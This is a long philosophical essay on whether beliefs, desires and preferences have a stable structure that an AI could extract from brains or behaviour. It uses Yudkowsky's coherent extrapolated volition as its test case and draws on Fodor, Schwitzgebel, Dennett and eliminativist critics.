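# Do preference, belief and desire have a stable structure that an AI could extract from brains or behaviour?

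## What extrapolating a volition requires, and the objection to it

Value learning is a family of proposals in AI safety in which a machine infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the early discussion, traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey described a learner that considers many possible sets of values, weighs each by its likelihood, and chooses its actions based on all of them.

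The motive for extrapolating a volition is that explicit goals tend to come out wrong. A superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", as Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem*, but the program may not match what its makers intended. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrate this with a genie that enforces whatever moral theory its owner supplies, exactly and everywhere. If the owner asks for the most pleasure possible, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful experience for ever. Hardly anyone wants that, even among people who would have said beforehand that pleasure is what matters.

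A value learner can draw on people's behaviour, statements and brain activity. It usually starts with behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from an agent's actions. The reward function assigns the scores that the agent seems to be trying to accumulate. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents each value, such as safety or thrift, by a function that scores things by how well they serve it. It represents a person's value system as a ranking that combines those scores according to how much each value matters to that person.

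Self-report includes answers to questions and the ratings companies use to train chatbots to give responses people like. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that these ratings capture only part of the process by which people value things, and proposes training models directly on human brain data. Whichever source the machine uses, the method assumes that the evidence reflects something reasonably definite in the person.

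Four terms need fixing before going further. A belief is an attitude of taking something to be true. A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be so. (What either of these amounts to in a physical creature is a long-running dispute in philosophy.) A preference is comparative: it ranks one option above another, and writers disagree over whether it is a state of mind or only a pattern in what someone chooses. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that a consistent chooser always picks the option with the highest expected number. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the chooser thinks each one is. For an option *a*:

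EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The sum is over the possible states of the world, *s*. The chooser assigns each state a probability *p*(*s*), and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking option *a* in state *s*. The formula represents beliefs with *p* and desires with *u*, so it separates them by construction, but this doesn't guarantee that a person's mind separates them in the same way.

### Fred and the two boxes

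Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is among the most ambitious proposals of this kind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had matured further together. "Our" refers to humanity, and much of the paper concerns how billions of volitions might combine. But the proposal starts from the volition of one person, which Yudkowsky introduces using the example of a man called Fred.

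Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what has gone wrong in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen box B if he had known the answer to a simple factual question.

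In terms of the formula, suppose Fred is 80% confident that the diamond is in box A rather than box B, and assign the diamond a utility of 1 and an empty box a utility of 0. For him, box A has an expected utility of 0.8 and box B has 0.2, so he asks for box A. To extrapolate his volition, the AI keeps his utilities but replaces his probabilities with the true ones. The expected utility of box A falls to 0 and that of box B rises to 1, so his extrapolated choice is box B.

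Suppose another man also thinks the diamond is probably in box A and asks for that box in the same words as Fred, but wants it because his grandfather carved it and does not care what is inside. Correcting his guess should not change which box the AI gives him. To treat both men properly, the AI has to know which part of each man's state is a belief about the diamond and which part is a desire, because it will correct the belief and preserve the desire.

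Yudkowsky's first two descriptions also depend on the distinction between belief and desire, even though they mention only disappointment and regret. An AI could perhaps predict those without sorting Fred's mind into beliefs and desires, but many interventions would lead him to pick box B and be content with it. Telling him where the diamond is would do this, and a drug that made him fond of box B might too. To count the information as helping Fred get what he wants and the drug as changing what he wants, the AI would have to distinguish his beliefs from his desires.

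More recent work on value learning has the same requirement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences while learning what they are. In a common simplification, the AI forms beliefs about the world independently of the human's and infers only the human's "tastes", the *u* in the formula, from the choices it observes. The paper points out that an AI and a human with identical tastes may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. Fred's helper is in this position. CEV would count the resulting disagreement as a success, but only if the AI has inferred the human's tastes correctly.

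Whether the AI should override the person in such a case is a separate, unsettled question. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that would let a machine infer some of a person's values from their other values. But it leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it barely affects health. CEV's answer is to go by what the smoker would want with accurate beliefs. Both the question and the answer presuppose that the false belief can be separated from the liking for cigarettes.

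The separation looks easy in the diamond example, which Yudkowsky acknowledges is a simple one. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real Fred that people skip the extrapolation and just say "Fred wants box B". In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could look into Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan and rejects it, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

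Here the AI has to find a belief, an emotion, a false account of a motive and a wish about what sort of person to be, and then work out which of them is driving the decision. Other people may be harder still. In an online discussion under Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, one commenter argued that CEV works only to the extent that a person's beliefs and desires are separate. The commenter's example was the man who wrote Time Cube, a notorious website that set out his own theory of time. Without his delusions, the commenter suggested, there would probably not be much of him left to extrapolate.

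### From a brain to a volition

Yudkowsky does not claim to know how the extrapolation would work. He notes that a person's volition cannot be observed directly, so the AI needs a procedure for constructing it. The procedure might start from "a complete readout of your brain-state" or from an approximate model of the person's mind-state. The AI adds what it knows about the world (such as which box holds the diamond), does "something complicated", and produces a construal of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls the complicated step the dynamic. He warns that giving a process this name does not ensure that it captures Fred's volition, since one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

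A brain-state readout is a physical record of neurons, their connections and their activity, and it doesn't label anything as a belief or a desire. A model of the mind-state is a psychological description, which may already use those terms. *Troubles with CEV Part1*, a critical post on LessWrong, notes this difference and favours the psychological model as a far less complicated starting point, provided the description makes sense to a machine that does not share human psychology. People infer each other's beliefs and desires without effort, and a description that relied on the reader to do this would leave the machine to work them out for itself.

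In a question-and-answer section, Yudkowsky says more about what the dynamic should approximate. He imagines a detailed model of each mind and a set of upgrades to it: inserting new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, or seeing what their opinion would be after fifty more years of growing up. The AI need not run any of this exactly. He writes that the key is to pose the problem so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact".

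He also proposes three measures of an extrapolation, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability in the result. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you had one but would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now, with your actual decision as the zero point. You would readily accept a short-distance volition once it was explained, as Fred would accept box B. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve in this category. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to you.

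Yudkowsky wants the AI to hold back where spread and muddle are high, meaning that wants are very uncertain or in strong conflict. This may not be enough protection where there was no definite want to begin with, a case that spread and muddle do not obviously cover.

Yudkowsky makes two admissions in the 2004 paper that bear on this. While arguing against giving an AI a short list of moral rules, he writes human motivation as a utility function with hundreds of additive parts to show how much such a list would miss. He then remarks that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", so the formalism itself introduces some mismatch with how people actually decide. He treats this mismatch as minor beside the larger problem of the missing parts. He also says that the technical challenge of CEV may be too hard, and that the problems he is still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined".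 An impossible problem can have an answer that nobody can reach, whereas an ill-defined one has no answer until someone states the question more precisely.

Newer proposals still refer to CEV, often to distinguish themselves from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it perhaps the most perfect form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help to discover, but does not find that idea very useful. *Position* (2026) would instead hold AI to minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and competence. It describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that CEV's only standard of correctness is what people would want, so the whole extrapolation problem has to be solved before there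 is any standard to apply.

### The objection

*Troubles with CEV Part1* opens its list of complaints with the worry that CEV relies on concepts that may be ill-defined, "not having a stable consistent structure in thingspace". Thingspace is forum shorthand for an imagined space in which every possible thing has a position according to its properties. A good concept picks out a cluster there, and a bad one picks out a scatter of points with little in common. The post has coherence, extrapolation and volition in mind, and goes on to the concept of a self. Applied to the materials from which a volition is built, the objection runs as follows:

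1. To extrapolate a person's volition, an AI must take the person's beliefs and desires as inputs, so that it can correct the beliefs and carry the desires forward.
2. "Belief", "desire" and "preference" may not correspond to anything with a consistent structure in the person's brain or behaviour.
3. If they do not, there may be no fact about what the person would want on reflection, and so nothing for the AI to find.

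The suspicion behind the second step is older than CEV. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous." He warned against assuming that people have well-defined wishes and merely have trouble expressing them.

The strength of the objection depends on how one reads "may not correspond". On the mildest reading, people have definite beliefs and desires, but these are hard to find because people's reports are unreliable, their actions fit several explanations and their brains are enormously complicated. *Troubles with CEV Part1* suggests this reading in places. It calls our preferences complex and opaque, and proposes that any method for predicting volitions should be shown to work on people as they are now before anyone trusts it with their extrapolated selves. If this reading is right, the conclusion in step 3 does not follow.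 The AI has a difficult measurement to make, and the remaining questions are what evidence it needs and whether any amount would be enough.

A more serious possibility is that a person has several partial structures, each fairly orderly, that disagree. In an example from the same post, its author values chocolate at 3 now, at 5 once it is in the mouth, and at 0 on reflecting how briefly the pleasure lasts and how long the fat stays. The post also returns to Fred, this time supposing he knows that the diamond comes from a war zone. He hates bloodshed and wishes he did not want such diamonds, but he wants this one anyway. Given his actual desire, he would choose box B, but he would choose neither box if he had the desires he wants to have.

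Wei Dai's post sharpens the difficulty with an invented agent in two parts. An unconscious "master" cares about health, sex, status and power. It steers a conscious "slave" through pleasure and pain, and can rewrite the slave's goals. The slave might sincerely love number theory for years because it serves the master's pursuit of status, then one day find it pointless and take up politics without knowing why. Dai asks whose preferences an AI should extract, and sees at least three options: those of the whole agent, which are in effect the master's; those of the slave alone; or some compromise. If the AI extracts the slave's preferences, the result will depend on whether it does so before or after such a change. Every state of this agent is open to inspection by stipulation, but the facts found there do not settle which set of preferences is the agent's own. Someone has to choose, using values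 that did not come from the extraction.

The strongest form of the objection is that no such structure exists, even in part. The brain has states that cause behaviour, but on this view "belief" and "desire" are an observer's way of summarising what those states do, and nothing in the person corresponds to them closely enough to be extracted and extrapolated. A reader of *Troubles with CEV Part1* wrote that the notion of a preference "exists in the map not the territory". Another LessWrong post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way values change with circumstances. A hunter-gatherer might come to love abstract mathematics if his life changed enough, but it would be wrong to say that mathematics was what he had really wanted all along. On this view, his values depend on the life he leads, and there is no further set that he "really" holds.

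In the comments on Dai's post, one person said that a physical description of the world includes no wants, preferences or utility functions, so ascribing them to a physical system is always a matter of interpretation. Another replied that a thermostat's physics closely matches a function that measures the gap between the actual temperature and a target one, and that in such a clear case, what the device aims at is not a matter of opinion. Describing a person would take a far more elaborate function, one that allowed for mistakes, since people often fail to get what they want. A third commenter pointed out that once flawed pursuit of a goal counts as a match, two different utility functions can fit the same physical object, and we need a theory of flaws to determine which one the object is pursuing badly.

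## What philosophers take beliefs and desires to be, and what a brain readout would show

Suppose an AI has a complete readout of Fred's brain at the moment he asks for box A, and knows enough physics to predict what his brain will do next. Whether the AI could find Fred's guess about the diamond, and his wish to have it, in that readout depends on what beliefs and desires are.

Philosophers' accounts of belief fall roughly into four families. Representationalists take a belief to be an item stored in the mind. Dispositionalists take it to be a cluster of tendencies to act and feel in certain ways. Interpretationists look for it in the overall pattern of a person's behaviour, described at a much coarser level than neurons. Eliminativists suspect that nothing in the person corresponds to the word "belief". Most of this literature is about belief, on the working assumption that desire is similar.

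### Stored items

Jerry Fodor defended the best-known version of representationalism in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that people think in a "language of thought", a system of symbols in the brain that combine into sentence-like structures. On his view, Fred believes that the diamond is in box A if his brain contains a structure with that meaning and uses it in the way characteristic of belief, for instance as a premise in reasoning. If his brain used the same structure in the way characteristic of desire, he would want the diamond to be in box A.

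Philosophers often picture beliefs and desires as sitting in two separate boxes in the head. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, say this picture is meant to show that a person can take different attitudes to the same content, such as believing it, doubting it or hoping for it. They warn against reading it as a map of where the mind stores beliefs and desires.

If representationalists are right, the correction that CEV needs is at least well defined. The AI would find the structure that means "the diamond is in box A", check that Fred's brain uses it as a belief, replace it with the truth, and leave the structures that work as desires unchanged.

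To find the structure in Fred's readout, an AI would still need to know how the brain encodes beliefs, as well as where to look. Similarly, nobody could read a letter from the voltages in a memory chip without knowing how the machine encodes text. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are committed representationalists who think the mind stores beliefs in the same sense as a computer stores data. But they call the programme of reducing a belief to a neural area or type "totally dead", because no general rule seems to link beliefs to particular areas.

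There is some evidence for such a code. In an experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice. People then responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3, so the effect ran in the direction of the inference, as one would expect if the brain were processing the sentence's logical form.

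The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is not a representationalist of Fodor's kind, gives a more general argument. The brain is a finite network, yet people learn new words, theories and skills almost without limit. Human language is the only known system of representation that gets such range from finite parts, so perhaps the brain uses something like a language too. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, thinks this argument makes the hypothesis worth pursuing but gives little reason to think it must be true.

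A familiar objection to the storage account of belief concerns how many beliefs would have to be stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, but do they believe that there are fewer than 127? Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading dispositionalist, argues that on a storage account the answer must be yes or no, and neither seems right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that an experimenter could find out. Other things being equal, retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one, so people should confirm "eight planets" faster than "fewer than 127".

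This answer seems fair, but it means that much of what we would ordinarily say Fred believes or wants would not be in the readout as an item. An AI extrapolating from the readout would have to work out what he would conclude if the question came up.

### Tendencies that are only partly there

Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that people are often in states where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. He thinks his account of belief can handle such states, and he summarised it in a later blog post, *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015). To believe something, on this account, is to be disposed to act and react like a stereotypical believer of it, other things being equal. If you believe there is bourbon in the cabinet, you will tend to go there when you want a Manhattan, and to feel disappointed if you find rye. A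 person can match the stereotype fully, barely or in part. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, his fuller statement of the view, presents it as a refinement of a slightly confused everyday concept.

In one of Schwitzgebel's cases, a man called Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his route will be closed. He drives towards it anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and does the same the next day. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel adds that Ben forgets to allow extra time for his commute, and persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route would take him right past the cleaner's.

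Ben has read and understood the message that the bridge is closed, and the closure isn't news to him when he gets there. But he drives, plans his mornings and shares out the chores like someone who thinks the bridge is open. Schwitzgebel would count this as an in-between case of belief. An AI with a perfect readout could work out each of Ben's tendencies and predict every wrong turn. On the dispositional account, it would then know everything there is to know about whether he believes the bridge is closed, but there would still be no yes-or-no answer for it to report.

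CEV is based on what a person would want "if we knew more", but it is unclear what that means for Ben. Giving him the information would change nothing, since he already has it. The AI could imagine a Ben who has read the email or one who also thinks of it at every junction, and the two would take different roads.

Philosophers have proposed several definite answers. In a similar case from the literature, Juliet sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but behaves as if they weren't. Schwitzgebel reports one proposal that she switches back and forth between two beliefs, and another that she holds the egalitarian belief throughout. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other, and that different mental processes use different fragments. On this view, Ben has stored the fact about the bridge, but the process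 that plans his route doesn't retrieve it.

They also object to dispositionalism itself, because it doesn't explain how beliefs cause anything. A glass breaks because something hits it, not because it is fragile, and its fragility depends on some underlying structure. If brain areas cannot supply the structure for belief, they argue, mental representations are the obvious candidate, and then the representations, rather than the dispositions, explain how beliefs have effects. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this difficulty in the 2015 post, where he lists it as one of two concerns that have nagged at him from the start.

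A card-sorting experiment illustrates the argument. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are quicker and more accurate than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions select the same cards. A representationalist can explain this by the structure of the belief, since someone who thinks of the task in terms of "not" has an extra step to perform with each card. A dispositionalist can describe the slower sorting as part of a different disposition but, according to the objection, cannot explain where that disposition comes from. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, similarly says that Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a surface pattern, while his opponents identify it with whatever causes the pattern.

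The objection is reasonable as a point about psychology, since something must produce Ben's tendencies, but fragments do not give the AI a single Ben to extrapolate. In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, a mother insists that her son does not smoke marijuana, feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and condemns a friend whose child smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't. The AI may be able to handle such conflicting beliefs by discarding whichever is false. But if desires are stored in the same fragmented way, two of them may conflict, and the AI can't use facts about the world to decide which to discard.

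### A pattern that a perfect physicist could miss

Donald Davidson, one of the founders of interpretationism, held that we discover what people think by making the best overall sense of what they say and do. Interpretationists therefore do not expect to find beliefs by examining the brain. Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given where it has been and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, a "true believer" is anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively.

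The definition seems to include too much, even a lectern, which always behaves as it would if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believed that it was already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by attributing beliefs and desires to it. With a person, attributing them is often the only practical way to predict what the person will do.

This raises the objection, set out in *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, that whether I have beliefs seems to depend on how clever my observer is. Dennett considers Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the particles alone. They have the brain-state readout from the previous section and a readout of everything else. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations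 of his vocal cords.

According to Dennett, the Martians can do all this and still not see what the broker was trying to do. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other finger movements, and so could a different broker with a different voice, and the market would have gone on in the same way. To see what the broker was trying to do, the Martians would have to group all these possible events together as orders for 500 shares.

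This is why a readout can predict every movement without revealing what someone wants. A prediction describes one course of events, but a want also concerns what the person would have done if the phone line had been dead or the price had doubled. The AI could use its physics to simulate those cases too, but the physics doesn't determine which cases to simulate or which results count as getting the same thing.

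Dennett's clearest illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows this rule and the current grid can predict the next grid with certainty, and there are no hidden parts. Yet someone could in principle build a computer out of the moving shapes on the grid and program it to play chess, using something like ten trillion cells.

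Someone studying that grid cell by cell could describe it completely without mentioning chess. To find the chess, they would have to guess that certain arrangements stand for pieces and moves. If they guess well, they can usually predict what the grid will do by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. They can discover the goal of checkmate this way and use the readout to confirm it, but they have to supply the idea of chess themselves.

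With people, the interpreter assumes more. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the desires a creature *ought* to have, starting with survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain. An AI using this method would assume a good deal about what is reasonable to want before it looked at anyone.

### Two interpreters, one person

If beliefs and desires are patterns, it matters whether a person has only one such pattern. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approaches this through six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which produces five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. He adds a different amount of random noise to each picture. In one the bars are almost perfect, in others they are speckled but visible, and in the noisiest nobody can see them.

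He uses compression to say when the pattern is real. You can always transmit a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. You can transmit a clean frame in fewer bits by sending "bar code" and a list of the exceptions. A pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

Information theory puts figures on this. If noise has flipped a fraction *n* of the dots at random, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average about

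900 × [−*n* log₂ *n* − (1 − *n*) log₂(1 − *n*)] bits.

Listing the flipped dots takes about 73 bits when 1% are flipped and about 730 when 25% are, still fewer than the 900 needed to describe the frame dot by dot. At 50%, the list itself takes 900 bits, so describing the frame as a bar code with exceptions saves nothing.

Dennett then imagines two people betting on which dot will come next. Jones uses the bar code pattern, accepts that he will often be wrong, and sets his odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his description is more complicated but makes fewer errors, perhaps 5%. Brown claims that his pattern is the real one, and Jones replies that he does much less work per bet and is getting just as rich. Dennett accepts both patterns as real, since both men do better than chance.

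He then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Each has a detailed account of her beliefs and desires, and the accounts mostly agree. When both predict correctly, both accounts look good, and when both are wrong, each man attributes the error to noise. When they disagree, Jones wins some of the bets and Brown wins others, in no pattern that either could use to improve his account. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

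Suppose Ella dies, as Brown predicted. Dennett denies that this shows Brown had the true account of her mind. Jones can count the death as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett agrees that a close look at her brain in the last moments would briefly favour Brown. But anyone who predicts her action from such details has stopped using beliefs and desires and is relying on the brain's machinery, which both interpreters had agreed to ignore. Over the long run, the two accounts may be equally good, and no deeper fact would make one of them the description of what she really believes and wants.

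Dennett thinks some interpretations are simply wrong, such as one that can be defended only by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. But he thinks more than one interpretation could survive this kind of test.

Davidson also accepted that different interpretations can fit one person equally well, but he thought this was as harmless as being able to give the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because his two interpreters, Jones and Brown, make different predictions. The disagreement matters a great deal for CEV, because an AI could use either interpretation and extrapolate to the same result if the two differed only as temperature scales do. But if they differ as Jones's and Brown's do, one may treat an action as a lapse while the other treats it as an expression of what Ella wants, and correcting her lapses under each interpretation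 would produce a different woman. A related conclusion follows from mathematical proofs about inferring preferences from choices.

Dennett's emphasis shifted on how often this would happen with real people. In 1981 he called radically different interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He compared the problem to a cipher, in which a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both work. By 1991 he described such cases as a genuine and stable possibility. The Ella example does not show that they occur, because he stipulates that neither man can improve his account. His stated aim in the 1991 paper was only to show that his view is quite possibly right.

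Fodor had a different explanation of noisy patterns, in which a perfectly regular rule produces the pattern and noise is added afterwards. The program behind Dennett's frames works this way, and perhaps beliefs do too. Dennett answers with another set of frames, made by scattering dots densely around five centres and thinly between them, then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The result looks very like the bar code pattern, though no rule alternating ten black dots with ten white ones produced it.

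Dennett suggests that language makes people's desires more precise. A diner who orders baked beans does not expect the waiter to ask how many. But people constantly have to say what they want more precisely than they wanted it, and once they have said it, they want exactly that. An AI that relied on what people say would therefore find their desires more precise than they were before anyone asked. A brain readout might show which explanation is right, just as a close look at the two sets of frames shows small differences in where the edges fall.

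Critics object to the idea of a real pattern for different reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that interpretationists, like dispositionalists, do not explain why beliefs form and change as they do. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, starts from the fact that data contain many patterns, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes the few that correspond to something in the world. Wallace (2024) is more sympathetic. He applies Dennett's idea to physics, where the same matter can be described as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another, and concludes that the idea partly explains how such descriptions relate.

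### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a LessWrong post, Scott Alexander describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene, and fires a laser at any area whose blue reading passes a threshold. That is its whole program, so a complete readout would fit in a sentence. Anyone watching would say the robot is trying to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow register as blue, the robot shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander says it would be like overfitting a curve to save the idea of a goal by adding exceptions, such as that the robot wants to minimise whatever currently registers as blue, except holograms.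 He concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything and simply executes its program, and that if anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's designers.

Dennett could reply that "it wants to destroy blue things" is a real pattern with some noise, and in ordinary rooms he would be right. But the description fails in unusual conditions, and extrapolating a person's volition means asking what they would want in those conditions, for example after fifty more years of growing up. A description that predicts someone very well in their actual life may therefore be no guide to their extrapolated volition.

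People are not much like this robot, because they plan. In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a robot that also plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad. It behaves like Alexander's robot, but it has the internal structure a representationalist would look for, with a stored picture of the world clearly separated from a stored goal.

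Dai then asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not a grid of coloured cells. It might want fewer objects that reflect blue light, or it might want fewer blue readings, which it could get by covering the camera. One commenter thought that the robot wants whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells in its model, and that this probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. The AI could read the goal directly from the robot's memory and still not know what would satisfy it.

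Something similar can happen to people. Suppose that a woman wants her dead father's soul to be at peace, and that there are no souls. Fred's helper could correct his belief without changing his desire, but correcting this woman's belief would leave her with a desire about something that doesn't exist. The AI would then have to decide what, if anything, should replace it.

Another commenter replied that human beings, unlike robots, can answer questions about themselves. If asked what he would want after such a change in his picture of the world, he would say that he has some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. On this view, extrapolation means asking whichever part of a person that person would want to answer. Someone else then imagined a robot that gives much the same speech when asked, then goes back to zapping blue. If the speech has no connection with the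 zapping, it is unclear why an AI should treat the speech as the robot's real preference. What people say is presumably more closely connected with what they do, though the example of Juliet suggests that the connection is sometimes loose.

Dennett's thermostat example offers some reassurance. A simple thermostat's states could be about temperature, the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what it is attached to. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer attachments would work. A human being has so many connections to the world that in practice only one interpretation fits. These connections may well settle what Fred means by a diamond, but they are less help with what he means by a soul, because there are no souls for him to be connected to.

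### Whether anything answers to the words

Paul Churchland drew a more drastic conclusion in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of why people behave as they do, and that it could be false, as theories about witches and caloric fluid were. In his view, the theory explains little about sleep, mental illness or learning, and has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Churchland describes a spoken statement as a one-dimensional projection of a "four- or five-dimensional 'solid'" in the brain. If that is right, the AI would find the higher-dimensional state in Fred's readout, and "I want the diamond" would express only part of it.

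Stephen Stich reached a similar position by examining how we ascribe beliefs. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) he describes Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could still say that President McKinley was assassinated but no longer knew whether he was dead. Stich argues that when we say what someone believes, we are judging how similar they are to us in the respects that interest us at the time, and that a science of the mind can do without such judgements.

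Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, said more exactly what everyday psychology requires: a person's reasons must be separate things inside them, so that one can cause an action while another plays no part. Suppose Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some email and to speak to her assistant. Either would have been enough, but we think it possible that she went for only one of them, which makes sense only if the two reasons are separate.

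They trained a small artificial neural network to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, and found that the same few connections stored all of the sentences, with no separate part for each one. If human memory works like this, they argued, there is no fact about which belief was active on a given occasion, and there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. But a network trained on sixteen sentences is weak evidence that human memory does work like this. Researchers have since looked for beliefs in language models, which are vastly larger.

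The standard defence of everyday psychology is that it works. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck, and you could not do it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A listener can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett's imagined Martians, who use only physics, can predict it too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Churchland himself called everyday psychology a marvellous intellectual achievement, so the two sides agree on how well it predicts.

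Dennett and Churchland disagree about whether neuroscience will find something better than beliefs and desires. Dennett grants that a full neural description would predict more, but he thinks it might be so cumbersome that nobody would give them up for it. He calls Churchland's expectation a hunch and offers to take bets.

The success of these predictions is good evidence that people's conduct has a real order, which the words "belief" and "desire" describe, but it does not show that the brain contains a matching order. Dennett treats these as separate empirical claims, and regards the first as confirmed beyond doubt and the second as open. The predictions are also fairly general. We cannot use the same method to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use. The method also gives no stable answer about people who contradict or deceive themselves, and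 Dennett thinks there is no fact about exactly what such people believe and desire. Yudkowsky's second Fred, who hates Steve and explains the hatred away, may be one of them.

### Action, pleasure and reward

Desire raises its own difficulty because several different things seem central to it. Someone who wants a diamond usually tries to get it, enjoys having it, and tends to repeat whatever led to it. Timothy Schroeder asks in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) which of these makes the state a desire and which are only its usual effects.

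Many philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to do what you think will bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in radios being on. It seems odd to say that an AI would be doing him a favour by turning on more radios. Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers" are also a counterexample, because they seem to have desires without any disposition to act. They cannot move or act at all, but they hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains.

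Feelings depend on mood, tiredness and expectations as well as on what a person wants. Someone with depression may get what they wanted and feel nothing, and it would be hasty to conclude that they never wanted it. This is a reason to doubt that pleasure is the core of desire, though the weather watchers example may suggest that it is.

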